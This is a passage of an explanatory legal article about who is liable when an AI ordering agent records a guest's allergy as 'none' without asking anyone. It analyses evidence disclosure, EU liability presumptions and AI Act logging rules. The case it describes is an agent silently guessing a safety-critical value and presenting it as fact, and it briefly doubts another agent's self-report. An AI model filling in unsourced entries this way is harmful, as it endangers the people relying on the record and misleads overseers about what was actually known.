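In the United States and England, each side in a lawsuit generally has to disclose relevant documents, including ones that damage its own case. Courts can also order outsiders, such as a model developer that hasn't been sued, to produce documents. Companies routinely delete old logs, so the guest's lawyer should write to each company soon after the injury, asking it to keep the agent's inputs, tool log, messages and saved notes, and to record the model version. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

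Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that existing legal processes are far too slow and ill-equipped to trace the evidence to a responsible person. They propose registering AI agents and tying each one to a named legal person. They are promoting their own system, and their argument seems overstated for a lunch order that passed through two or three companies' computers, but it is more convincing when agents from many companies act on each other's outputs.

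Sometimes a court can infer carelessness from the event itself, under a rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street, and he didn't have to explain why it fell. The law professor Anat Lior gave Axios a modern example, an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light. A court could reasonably infer fault from that incident without examining the vehicle's data.

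The lunch is less clear-cut than a red light, because a false "none" might mean that somebody asked and the guest forgot to reply. The inference becomes much stronger once the guest and the office manager testify that nobody asked. It must also point to a particular defendant, and courts have traditionally looked for one that controlled whatever caused the harm. Here the vendor controlled the agent's design and the event company controlled its permissions.

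American product liability law has a similar rule that partly avoids this problem. Under section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a court can infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and wasn't solely the result of other causes. The guest wouldn't have to identify the flaw in the software.

### The Directive's rules on evidence

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will give claimants more help. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence the defendant holds. The guest's testimony and the caterer's form should be enough. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets. They can also require a defendant to present its evidence in an understandable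 form, so the vendor might have to turn a 300-line log into a readable timeline.

Article 9 applies only between the claimant and the defendant. The event company is probably not liable under the Directive, so the guest would have to rely on national law to get the company's logs.

Article 10 leaves the guest to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it requires courts to presume a defect in three situations:

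- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that nobody yet knows how serious a disclosure failure must be, or whether a technical breach will be enough. The third situation probably does not cover the lunch, because the Directive's preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle, whereas "none" looks like a normal answer.

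Another presumption in Article 10 may help the guest more. It covers claims that remain excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity, and would require the guest to show only that a defect was likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty and adds that claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics. Once the guest has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the injury if the damage is typical of that defect. An allergic reaction, for example, is typical of a false allergy entry. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a log showing that the office manager typed "none" herself.

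### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor how the system works. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments that postponed the start of this duty to:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring
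- 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product safety laws, such as those in medical devices

Systems already in use on those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

An agent that orders lunch is very unlikely to count as high-risk. The appliedAI Institute notes that even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specify exactly which data to record. The Act gives a detailed minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. A log could therefore satisfy Article 12 without recording whether a value had a source.

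A provider could also lawfully delete the decisive log two and a half years before the injured person's deadline to sue. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, subject to other law such as data protection. Bauer Group's draft compliance notes, *Record-Keeping*, list the same minimum for deployers. The product liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

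The European Union amendments also let the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, order some companies to keep data. That power is for enforcing the Act, and the office may use the data it collects only for that purpose, so an injured person can't count on it for evidence.

### When nobody kept a log

The consequences of a missing log depend on whether the company destroyed it or never made one. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal judge can act if a company should have kept electronic records for a lawsuit but lost them because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and they can't be replaced. The judge can order measures to repair the harm to the injured person's case, but can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive the injured person of them. A company that deleted its logs on a normal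 schedule, before it had any reason to expect a claim, would probably face no penalty.

English judges have more discretion to draw conclusions when a party fails to produce evidence it could be expected to have. The preamble to the EU Directive applies the presumption of defect to products that lack legally required logging equipment. That won't help the lunch guest, because no law requires this agent to keep a log. A vendor that recorded nothing also hasn't clearly broken Article 9, which covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The guest would have to rely instead on the presumption for claims that are excessively difficult to prove.

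The guest can't claim compensation for the missing log, because it didn't cause the allergic reaction. But the lack of a log can also weaken the vendor's defense. If the guest's witnesses are believable, the vendor has no evidence to contradict them, and it can't prove that it sent a flag or that the office manager approved the entry.

### How much should a vendor record?

Vendors can reasonably object that detailed logs would expose them to being judged in hindsight. Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders a month and makes three routine assumptions in each. After an injury, a lawyer could pick the one harmful assumption out of the 3,000 logged that month and ask why nobody had acted on it. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards, but still advises documenting risk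 controls.

Jurors are legally required to judge the company's conduct by what was reasonable at the time, and a log entry showing that the agent assumed cream napkins doesn't prove carelessness. Jurors may not follow that standard, so a vendor has good reason to sort its records by risk, just as it should sort its agent's questions. The submitted form is enough of a record for napkins, but the record for allergies should include the value, its source or the words "no source", any message to the user, any reply, the times, and the versions of the model and its instructions.

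*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough for high-risk work involving people and AI. The minimum record it proposes includes signs of what the system relied on, points where a person exercised oversight, and who made the final decision. For the lunch, a complete tool log could prove the guess without these additions, but only after an expert had read all of it. If the allergy entry were marked "no source", that line alone would prove the guess.

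That label is reliable only if ordinary code creates it, because a label written by the language model would raise the same doubts as the PocketOS agent's confession. Information about allergies is health data under EU privacy law, so the record should point to a guest's message instead of copying it. The vendor should keep these few lines until the deadline for an injury claim has passed, but can delete assumptions about napkins much sooner.
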